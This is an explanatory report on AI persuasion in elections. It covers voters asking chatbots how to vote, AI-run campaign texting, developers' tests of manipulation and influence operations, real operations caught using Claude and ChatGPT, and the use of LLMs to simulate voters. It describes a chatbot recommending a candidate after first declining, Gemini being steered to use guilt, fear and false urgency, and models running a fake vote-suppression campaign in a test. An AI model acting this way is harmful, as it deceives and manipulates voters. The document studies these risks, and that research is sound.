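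A tiny share of conversations can still involve many people. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, a keyword search found that 0.74% of conversations during the eight weeks concerned the midterms. Participants held about 64 conversations each, so there was roughly one midterm conversation for every two people. But they were paid to use the platform heavily and were more politically engaged than the average voter. Claude's users are not typical either, since the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that only about 4% of American adults used Claude in a given week.

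The share of AI use related to elections also rises before a vote. In Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), election-related activity was under 0.5% of overall use but just over 1% in the weeks before the American election. This timing helps a persuader because an effect has less time to fade before people vote.

Reporters have found voters for whom a chatbot clearly mattered. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes a Los Angeles Democrat who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to choose. Claude declined at first, but when she asked how to keep a Republican out of the final round of the mayoral election, it recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate she was considering. Another Californian, facing 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot, asked Claude which of them fitted his values, and filled out the ballot in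 under half an hour.

Voters have few other cues in these little-known contests, so a chatbot's answer could matter more than in a presidential race. But the stories don't show what the voters would have done without a chatbot. The woman in Los Angeles wanted to block a particular candidate and might have reached the same choice by reading the polls. Other voters may simply have saved time. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) quotes Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, who thinks chatbots may reinforce the way a voter already leans. That could make people more confident without changing how they vote.

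The British institute tested whether using chatbots changes what people know. In randomised trials, 2,858 people researched political issues such as immigration and climate change using either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool, even when the researchers had told the chatbots to be more persuasive.

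Comparing chatbots with search engines is useful because many voters would otherwise have used a search engine. If both leave people with the same beliefs, switching to a chatbot changes few votes, however many people switch. But the trials measured factual beliefs in short sessions, not support for candidates. A chatbot could still favour one side by selecting which accurate facts to give.

Chatbot errors can also influence votes without any intention to persuade. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. Someone given the wrong polling date could miss the vote without changing their opinion, so the error would not show up as a persuasion effect.

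### Who could use that free attention

A campaign can't use these conversations directly, because it doesn't control the chatbot. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that people who ask Claude about politics should get balanced answers. Campaigns can still try to influence what a chatbot finds. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes strategists who publish more material online in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. In the same article, Velez says he thinks current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Neither observation includes an estimate of the effect on votes.

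A company could instruct its chatbot to take sides. Velez and colleagues designed their covert experiment to imitate this, on an issue where they expected opinions to move easily. Their estimated effect of 1 point would mean 10,000 votes gained for every million users, but the interval runs from a loss of 16,000 to a gain of 37,000. Velez and colleagues would expect a smaller effect in a prominent election.

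The formula also leaves out how users react to covert persuasion. People with the covert chatbot were somewhat more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and their willingness to keep using it was 0.11 standard deviations lower. They didn't use it less during the experiment, but they were being paid then. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully could expect a larger effect on opinion, but also more suspicion from users and a greater chance that outside auditors would notice.

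### Texts from campaigns

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms used a more direct method by texting voters and letting an AI answer those who replied. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person usually writes and sends the first message, often a short introduction and a question, and the AI takes over when the voter responds. Convos, the company that texted voters in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that target.

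CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that AI texting systems record what voters care about and only sometimes try to change their minds. One user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that his campaign was listening.

The companies' own figures suggest that texting, like Meta advertisements, draws few people into conversation. Vector Political, another seller, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which is between 0.5% and 2% of everyone contacted. The company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. The Convos campaign in Wisconsin and the Meta trial that paid people a dollar had similar rates.

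At that rate, a conversation costs about a hundred times as much as a text. Texting would be cheaper than Prolific only if each message cost less than about 2.3 cents, but it offers a much larger pool of voters, and a campaign can choose those in its own district.

The formula gives a rough estimate of what Vector Political's texts might have achieved if all 25,000 conversations, across all of the company's campaigns, had been attempts to persuade. A lasting effect of 5 points would have won 1,250 supporters for a policy if the whole effect remained in real conditions, and 175 if 14% of it did. For a presidential candidate, an immediate effect of 2 points, a third of which lasts, would have won about 170 votes if the whole lasting effect remained in real conditions, and about 23 if 14% of it did.

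Reply rates could rise in future if voters find the answers useful, or fall as the messages multiply. NPR interviewed a woman in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day and finds them "super, super annoying", a familiar problem with human texts too. North Dakota and California require campaigns to say in the first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant. Disclosure may not weaken the argument for voters who stay in the conversation, since it made no difference in the survey experiment by Chen and colleagues. But those participants were being paid to talk, whereas a voter who learns that a text comes from a machine can delete it.

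## Developers' tests for manipulation and influence campaigns

AI developers test how persuasive or manipulative their models are, usually before release, and some also report on the propagandists they catch using those models. The most useful test for judging a model's effect on elections would measure whether people change their minds and compare the model with a human persuader. Of the main tests by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, only one, from 2024, does both.

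### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

In the largest test, published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues studied Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in total. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

Participants first gave an opinion from 0 to 100, for example on whether police should use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance experiments they divided an imaginary sum between two invented funds, and in the health experiments they chose between two invented supplements. About two-thirds then talked to the chatbot for at least five rounds. Its hidden goal was always to move the person towards one option. Under "non-explicit steering", the researchers also told it not to deceive the person or make up information. Under "explicit steering", they told it to use specific manipulative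 tactics. The rest, the control group, turned over cards with short arguments.

The cards also favoured one side, so the results show what a conversation with Gemini adds to reading a few slanted arguments. No human persuader took part, and the effects would probably look larger against a control group that saw no persuasion.

The table gives the percentage of participants with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. "Switched" means that someone who began on the other side crossed the midpoint. "Strengthened" means that someone who began neutral or on the favoured side moved at least halfway to the favoured end of the scale.

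| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Switched | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy | Strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy | Agreed to sign a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy | Gave up some of a bonus to a campaign group | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance | Switched | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance | Strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance | Asked to see an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
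| Finance | Invested some of a bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health | Switched | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health | Strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health | Asked to see an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health | Gave up some of a bonus for a trial supply | 10 | 10 | 11 |

On policy, clearly more people switched sides, came to hold their view more strongly or agreed to sign a petition with the chatbot than with the cards. The rise in donations could be due to chance.

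The petition result partly double-counts the change of opinion. The petition always matched the participant's final view, and a signature counted only if it supported the side the chatbot or cards argued for. Changing people's views therefore raises the signing rate even if nobody becomes more willing to sign. By a rough calculation, this could explain more than half of the increase. Signing was also anonymous, which is a weaker commitment than signing with a name and email address, as people did in the British petition experiments.

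Gemini had its largest effects on opinions about investments, perhaps because the funds were invented and people had no long-standing loyalty to them. On health, the chatbot was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences unless it was instructed to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it repetitive, and that the health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing. The same model can therefore look highly persuasive on one subject and weaker than a set of cards on another, and none of the experiments tested opinions about a candidate.

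The researchers also warn that results from one country may not apply in another. Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to sign and donate in the policy experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their views. But this comparison combines people who talked to Gemini with people who only read cards, so it shows that participants in the three countries behaved differently, not that the chatbot affected them differently.

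### Why more manipulation did not reliably persuade more people

To measure propensity, a second AI model checked Gemini's replies in the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or disparaging another group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the person
- casting doubt on the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
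- false urgency

At least one of these appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive on policy.

One likely reason is that most replies contained none of the tactics, even when the chatbot had instructions to use them. Both versions could spend much of the conversation on ordinary arguments, which may account for most of the persuasion. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the chatbot appealed to guilt or fear, and more often in those where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on outside sources. This does not prove that appeals to guilt backfire, because a chatbot may use them when someone is already resisting.

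Manipulation may help a little. Explicit steering did better on all twelve outcomes in the table before rounding, and three of the differences were statistically significant: switching and strengthening on health, and strengthening on finance. Among people who initially held the opposing view on a policy question, the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 9 percentage points from explicit steering. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so the study cannot link how often tactics were used to the clearer differences in health and finance.

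The counts are also uncertain. The AI model that checked for tactics was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human labels on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set. On a small sample of the difficult cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and lay raters agreed with the experts even less. Such errors would make any real link between tactics and persuasion look weaker than it is.

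Akbulut and colleagues also had AI models play the participants. With these simulated users, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice as often as with real people. A developer that tested only with simulated users would have overestimated how often the model used these tactics with real people.

### OpenAI's earlier tests and current rules

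OpenAI's earlier tests did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. For o1, the 2024 model whose risk assessment Chen and colleagues criticised, people rated the persuasiveness of replies by the model and by users of an online debating forum. These ratings allowed a comparison with humans, but only of how persuasive the replies seemed. In other tests, the model tried to talk a second AI model into handing over money or saying a secret word.

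A model's success at persuading another AI is hard to interpret. The second model has no money to lose and no party loyalty, and researchers can make it easier or harder to persuade by changing its instructions. A high score may show skill at exploiting a particular model's weaknesses, which voters may not share.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links test results to safeguards. It said it would address persuasion through rules for model behavior, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. Its plans for the American midterms were similar. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that OpenAI prohibited mass messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure and refused political advertisements. OpenAI's formal policy bans any use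 for political campaigning, but its election statement seems to allow some, so campaigns may find it hard to tell what is permitted. Such rules can limit how people use a model, but they do not measure how persuasive it is.

### Anthropic's tests of whole campaigns

In 2024, Anthropic measured persuasion by asking people to rate their agreement with claims before and after reading short arguments, some written by other people and some by its Claude models. The arguments by Claude 3 Opus, its most capable model at the time, were about as persuasive as the human ones. This is the only developer test that both measured persuasion on people and compared AI with human persuaders, but it used single written arguments, and the model is now several generations old.

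Some of Anthropic's 2026 tests concern influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion by deceptive means such as fake identities. One measures whether a model refuses to help, using simulated conversations that imitate propagandists' step-by-step methods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94% of the time. Both scored close to 100% on a broader set of single election-related requests.

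A newer test measures whether a model can plan and run an entire influence campaign without a person directing each step. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on the system card (the document that reports a model's safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the test, which uses a simulated social media platform with moderation and other obstacles. In one of the test's two scenarios, the model had to run a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting.

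With their safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Anthropic also tested versions without safeguards to see what the models could do if they did not refuse. Only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction.

Anthropic has also tested later models, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, on running influence operations by themselves. In Anthropic's separate test of longer conversations about election integrity, Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline responses than Opus 4.8.

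The test shows whether a model can create accounts, write posts and get past moderators, which is the work that comes before reaching people, the first step in the formula for votes gained. No voter reads the posts, so a model could complete every task without persuading anyone. The test is still useful, because a model that could run a campaign alone would make campaigns much cheaper to attempt.

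| Test | What it counts | Does it measure human persuasion? | Human yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Changes of opinion and actions | Yes | None; the comparison is with slanted cards |
| OpenAI, rated replies, 2024 | How persuasive a reply seems | No | Replies by forum users |
| OpenAI, games between models, 2024 | Whether another AI gives in | No | None |
| Anthropic, short arguments, 2024 | Changes of opinion | Yes | Arguments written by people |
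| Anthropic, whole campaigns, 2026 | Tasks completed on a simulated platform | No | None |

### Operations that companies have caught

Companies that detect real influence operations rarely see much of the operations' audiences. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine operations that used Claude. Anthropic can often see the operators planning and writing their material, but once the material leaves Claude, the company relies on public sources and other companies' data.

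In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian operation. Both companies rate operations from 1 to 6 by how far their material spreads. The table combines the two accounts.

| Operation | What it produced | Rating | Evidence about the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian front organisation in Latin America (OpenAI) | Fake leaks and audio clips, plus research by local staff | 5 | Fact-checks and official denials |
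| Iranian fake journalists (OpenAI) | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 | Few comments or reactions |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Daily news and talking points | 4 | Broadcast on FM radio; no listener figures |
| Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans and posts in six languages | 3 | Sympathetic channels shared some of it |
| Fake news for a Bangladeshi party's supporters | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | 3 | Matching videos on several channels, but no evidence of wider reach |
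| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 | No confirmed broad attention or effect on policy |
| French advertising agency | 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | 2 | Little visible engagement |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts | 2 | Millions of views by the operator's own count |
| Iranian opposition network | Posts, videos and private chats | 2 | Unclear how much engagement was genuine |
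| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 tweets | 1 | No sign of reaching real people |
| Russian state media staff | Articles and broadcast text | None given | From about 2,000 views of one post to material that went on air |

The French network published articles in about 20 languages and used more than 250 fake commenters to promote them, but hardly anyone seems to have responded. It would have scored very well on a test that counted completed tasks, even though it seems to have had little influence.

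View counts can also mislead, because they can be faked. The Malaysian platform let its operator set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. The platform also used census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies, but Anthropic found no evidence that its material spread into genuine communities.

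Even a genuine view is unlikely to change a vote. If the Russian state media post with about 2,000 views had been as effective as the presidential advertisements that Coppock and colleagues showed to survey participants, it would have changed about 14 votes.

The ratings measure spread, and an operation can get a middling rating without much of an audience. The Bangladeshi operation got a 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence that they reached people beyond the accounts that posted them.

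OpenAI's two ratings are unusual. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that few of the company's earlier cases rose above 1 or 2. During protests in Bolivia, the Russian operation released a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied this. The denial is good evidence that officials noticed the claim and thought it worth answering, but it does not show how many people believed the recording or changed their politics because of it.

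It is also unclear how much of that reach came from AI. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The Russian operators ran a research centre whose Latin American employees wrote much of its material themselves, apparently without knowing who they worked for. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT for fake documents, audio scripts and updates to their bosses. Help with office work such as these updates can make an operation cheaper without making its messages more convincing.

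The operations that got furthest tended to use outlets that already had an audience. The Russian-run material in the Central African Republic went out on an established radio station, and the Iranian articles appeared in existing publications, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. This fits a point OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo made two years earlier, that AI helps propagandists write and translate more but does not solve their main problem, which is getting the material in front of people in a credible way (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024).

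Other cases mostly fit the same pattern. In August 2026 OpenAI described another Russian campaign built around a fake think tank. The campaign appeared to have reached relatively small audiences. Outside the AI companies, Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that some operations relying on mass-produced AI content got very little visible engagement.

These cases cannot show how effective AI propaganda is in general, because companies can report only the operations they catch, and those that escape detection may also be good at persuading people. Anthropic chose notable cases rather than typical ones, and stopped some of the operations before they could build an audience. According to Bernard, Google's latest bulletin on influence operations mentions none that used Google's own generative AI, but there may have been some.

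The case closest to the chatbot experiments involved private conversations. Members of the Iranian opposition network had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate the activist's writing style and discuss politics with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved. A message from a trusted acquaintance might be more persuasive than one from a stranger's chatbot, and it easily gets attention. But Anthropic gives no evidence about whether any of the contacts changed their minds.

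## Do simulated people change their minds as real people do?

Persuasion experiments would be much quicker and cheaper with simulated participants. A simulated participant is an LLM told to answer as a particular person, or type of person, would.

A researcher writes a prompt that describes a person (a 52-year-old woman with a college degree, say), shows the message and asks the survey questions. The researcher repeats this for thousands of descriptions, with and without the message, and estimates the persuasion effect by comparing the answers. If the description comes from data about one real individual, such as interviews or past survey answers, researchers call the simulated person a digital twin.

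A simulation can match people in some respects and fail in others. Simulated voters need realistic starting opinions, because the number of votes a message wins depends on how many people start near the midpoint. Their opinions must change by the right amount on average, and the changes must vary between people as they do in reality, since an average shift of one point could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a long way. The messages that work best on real people must also work best on simulated ones, or a campaign can't use the simulation to choose between messages.

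### Predicting the results of 70 experiments

The best evidence that simulated people respond as real people do comes from Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants, and had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to each message. The correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

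GPT-4 may have seen some of these experiments in training, but the correlation stayed high for studies that became public only after its training data ended. Such checks are rare. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 comparisons between LLMs and people, in which only the GPT-4 study used new material.

A high correlation shows that the predictions rise and fall with the real effects, but not that they are the right size. Suppose a campaign tests four messages, with effects in percentage points:

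| Message | Real effect | Forecast X | Forecast Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 7 |

Both forecasts correlate perfectly with the real effects, and both correctly rank message D first. But Forecast X doubles every effect, so a campaign that relied on it would expect 80 new supporters per 1,000 people from message D and get 40. Forecast Y adds three points to every effect, so it fails to show that message A backfires.

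GPT-4's actual errors resembled Forecast X. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026, notes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Halving every prediction would help if the exaggeration were constant, but the 70 experiments tested text-based survey messages, and nobody has shown that the same factor applies to a long conversation with a chatbot.

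Small effects are a particular problem when simulating election persuasion. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025), whose work Hullman and colleagues review, had LLMs repeat 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also gave statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A simulation with that tendency could easily show an effect for a late presidential advertisement that does almost nothing to real voters.

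Ranking messages is a more promising use, including for people with bad intentions, because choosing the most effective message doesn't require knowing the size of its effect. According to Bickley, the researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts might still help a propagandist choose the most damaging ones.

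### Starting opinions

Two studies from 2026 asked LLMs to reproduce the opinions particular people held before anyone tried to influence them, and the models did badly. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, July 2026) reported an experiment with 391 British adults. Participants rated their support for universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. They then read three Reddit comments on each subject and rated their support again.

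Six LLMs received each participant's demographic details, personality scores and familiarity with the subject. None reproduced the spread of starting opinions. They simulated too few people who strongly agreed or disagreed.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, May 2026) had reported a similar failure on more political subjects. The researchers made digital twins of 341 people who had rated true and false statements about immigration and about oil and fuel, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The people's average rating was 2.25, while the twins' averages across 12 open models ranged from 0.86 for Qwen3 4B to 3.10 for Gemma 3 4B. Only two models, the older Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, gave answers whose distribution did not differ significantly from the human one.

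All six reasoning models, which work through a question in text before answering, agreed with the statements less than people did. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that these models may have been better at recognising the false ones. If so, knowledge that is useful in an assistant also makes a model a poor stand-in for a voter with a mistaken belief.

The descriptions may have contained too little information. Age and personality don't reveal much about what someone thinks of penalty shootouts, but party loyalty would probably help a lot in predicting a vote. Park and colleagues (2024) built twins from long interviews with about 1,000 people. These twins predicted answers to a general survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But a richer description doesn't guarantee success. *AI agents not ready to replace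 humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study in which digital twins did not replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

### How often and how far opinions move

Researchers can avoid guessing starting opinions by asking real people for them and simulating only what happens next. In their main test, Pohl and colleagues gave each model the participant's real first rating and the same three comments. The table shows the results in points on the five-point scale. "Bias" is the average real rating minus the average simulated one, and "error" is the average absolute difference between a person's real second rating and the simulated one.

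| Model | Bias | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's bias was statistically significant after an adjustment for testing six models. When the models started from their own guesses instead, all six got the second ratings significantly wrong.

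Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest bias but the second-largest error, because its many overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Larger models usually had smaller errors within a family, but size predicted error poorly across families. For example, the lightweight Gemini 3 Flash did better than GPT-5.2.

Even with the right starting point, simulated people changed their minds differently from real participants, who more often kept their opinion but tended to move further when they changed it. The models produced many small changes. The average change is 0.2 points whether 10 people in 100 move two points or 20 move one point, but the number who cross from opposition to support may be quite different.

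The twins in the May study also changed their ratings too readily. After giving a first rating, participants saw other people's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. Proma and colleagues measured conformity as the correlation between how far a person started from the others' average and how far the person then moved towards it. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, with eight of those differences statistically significant. Gemma 3 27B came closest to the human figure, at 0.34. Larger models were not reliably closer to it, since Qwen3 32B conformed more (0.45) than Qwen3 8B (0.38).

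Some of this extra conformity may come from the models' bad starting opinions. The models revised their own first guesses, and a guess far from everyone else's leaves more room to move towards the group. Developers also train models to be agreeable, which might make simulated people give way too easily. Pohl and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing versions of one model family, OLMo 3, from different stages of post-training, but found no general trend in accuracy.

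Simulated voters who change their minds too readily would make a chatbot look more persuasive than it is. The problem could grow in simulations with several rounds of discussion, such as networks of interacting agents, because each round starts from opinions the model produced in the previous one. Pohl and colleagues call this simulation drift, though their experiment covered only one round.

### Reactions to the same arguments

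*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, August 2026) tested whether models can identify which arguments change someone's mind. The researchers used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A poster who changes their view publicly credits the reply responsible. The researchers assembled 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Playing the role of the poster, eight models read each reply separately and judged whether it would change their view.

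The models' agreement with the real posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Half of the replies had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-5.5 was right about 59% of the time and GPT-4o mini about 54%.

The models made different kinds of mistakes. The study's error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged about 80% of the replies persuasive, while GLM-4.7 judged only about 33% persuasive. The wording of the task mattered just as much. When the researchers asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, instead of playing the poster, its figure fell to about 20%, so a persuasion rate estimated with this model could vary widely with the prompt.

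A person guessing how a stranger reacted might not do much better than 59%, and the study doesn't report that comparison. The models were also given no information about the posters beyond what they had written. But random differences between people can't explain why posters were more likely to credit replies that brought in new material, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

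Chen, Chen and Li also report that models gave too little weight to emotional appeals. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of simulated ones, on average. Only about 60 replies (1%) were of this type, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

In the British experiment, too, the models' rankings of the three comments by how convincing they were had almost no relation to the participants' rankings, with correlations from −0.04 to 0.02. This is partly because participants disagreed with one another about which comments were convincing, which limits how accurate any forecast could be. The models' rankings were more consistent, as if there were one typical reader.

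Small changes in wording also affected models and people differently. Half of the British participants rated the statement that everyone should receive a basic income, and half rated its opposite. After participants read the comments, support for basic income fell by 0.43 points in one group and 0.36 in the other. In Gemini's simulation, it fell by 0.54 and 0.05, respectively. Gemini, which had the lowest error in the table, thus got the average roughly right by overstating the change in one group and missing most of the change in the other.

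### Correcting a simulation with a human sample

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of making simulated results trustworthy. In heuristic validation, a researcher checks that an LLM matches people in some experiments and then relies on it in similar ones. In statistical calibration, the researcher collects some human answers in the new experiment itself and uses them to correct the simulation.

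Heuristic validation is good enough for exploring ideas, such as choosing which of 50 messages to test on people, but it can't guarantee a correct estimate. Even an accurate model may make errors related to the question under study. For example, a model might overstate how far Republicans move and understate how far Democrats do, which would make its average look right but any comparison of the parties wrong. When Egami and colleagues (2024) used 90%-accurate LLM labels in a statistical analysis, the estimate was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

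Calibration uses the LLM to adjust for luck in who ended up in the human sample. One version, prediction-powered inference, works as follows, with invented figures for a persuasion experiment:

1. Run the experiment on 1,000 people. The message moves them by 4 points.
2. Have the LLM predict the answers of the same 1,000 people from their descriptions and the message or control condition they received. The simulated effect is 9 points.
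3. Have the LLM do the same for 20,000 other descriptions from the same population. The simulated effect is 8 points.
4. Subtract the larger group's simulated effect from the smaller group's, which gives 1 point. The LLM exaggerates in both groups, so the exaggeration cancels out on average. The remaining gap suggests that the 1,000 people happened to produce a slightly larger effect than the population would.
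5. Subtract a fraction of that gap, λ, from the human result.

In one line:

corrected effect = human effect − λ × (simulated effect, same people − simulated effect, larger group)

The researcher uses the data to choose the λ that makes the estimate as precise as possible. If the LLM's predictions are useless, λ will be close to 0 and the estimate will stay close to the human result. If they are informative but twice as large as they should be, λ will be around 0.5, and the corrected effect is 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 points.

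With large enough samples, this method gives estimates without systematic bias and valid margins of error, however biased the LLM is. A properly tuned λ also makes the result at least as precise as the human data alone. These guarantees require that both groups come from the same population, or that the researcher can weight them to match it, and that the LLM did not train on their answers. They apply across many samples, so any single corrected estimate can still be wrong. Because the human sample is the standard for the correction, correcting a survey experiment gives a better estimate of the survey effect but doesn't remove the need for a field discount.

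So far, adding simulated responses to human ones has improved precision only slightly. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The resulting estimate was as precise as one based on at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. In another application, to two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14%.

The reason is that calibration depends on predicting individuals. For a simple average from n people and N simulated ones,

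effective sample size = n ÷ (1 − r² × N ÷ (n + N))

where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers across individuals. A gain of 13% corresponds to an r of only about 0.35. The 0.85 from the 70 experiments is a correlation between average effects, so it can't go into this formula. If models could predict individuals that well, a very large simulation would make each human participant worth about 3.6.

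A 13% gain would reduce the 39,000 people per group needed to detect a one-point effect on turnout to about 34,600, which helps but still requires a huge experiment. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to correct the simulation would do just as well with the human data alone. The answer depends on how much real participants and predictions cost, and *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software for dividing a budget between them.

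### Does a simulation need human psychology?

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) object more broadly in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that LLMs learn from text, so they can be expected to give humanlike answers to wording similar to what they have seen, but not to new situations that are similar only in meaning. Psychologists run experiments because they don't know how people will respond to something new.

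To test this, the researchers took 30 moral scenarios on which LLMs were known to agree with people and changed a few words in each. In one, a man "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", and the researchers changed "to shame him" to "to shave him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4, the average human rating rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while GPT-4o mini's rating hardly changed, from −3.9 to −3.8.

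Across all the scenarios, the ratings of 374 Americans changed by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 for GPT-4o mini and 1.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Correlations between human and model ratings fell from at least 0.97 on the original wording to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new wording. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, did no better than Llama itself.

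The four models are old, and a current one might well distinguish shaming from shaving. But the test shows that near-perfect agreement on familiar material can disappear when the material changes slightly, and political campaigns constantly produce new material.

The usual reply is that a forecast can be accurate without reproducing how people think. Party registration, for example, predicts votes well but doesn't describe voters' reasoning. Hullman and colleagues similarly argue that researchers can learn from LLM answers without knowing how the model produces them, as long as they rigorously account for how those answers differ from human ones.

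The reply works where researchers can check simulated answers against human ones. Analysts trust party registration because they have compared it with many past elections. Nobody has a comparable record of how voters respond to weeks of conversation with a persuasive chatbot, so a simulation of those responses would depend on the model generalising as people do, and Schröder and colleagues doubt that it can.

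## Simulated influence campaigns and elections

Some researchers simulate whole societies instead of single participants, using LLM agents that follow one another, read feeds, post messages and vote. These simulations can include factors that survey experiments leave out, such as reach, repeated contact and people passing a message on. They can also go wrong in more ways, because each agent's reaction becomes part of what the others see.

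### A simulated copy of Facebook's turnout experiment

One simulation can be compared with a large human experiment. On 2 November 2010, the day of the American midterm elections, Bond, Fariss and colleagues tested reminders to vote on about 61 million adult Facebook users (*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, 2012). Most users saw a "social message" that encouraged them to vote, linked to polling places, and showed an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had. About 611,000 users saw the same message without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no message.

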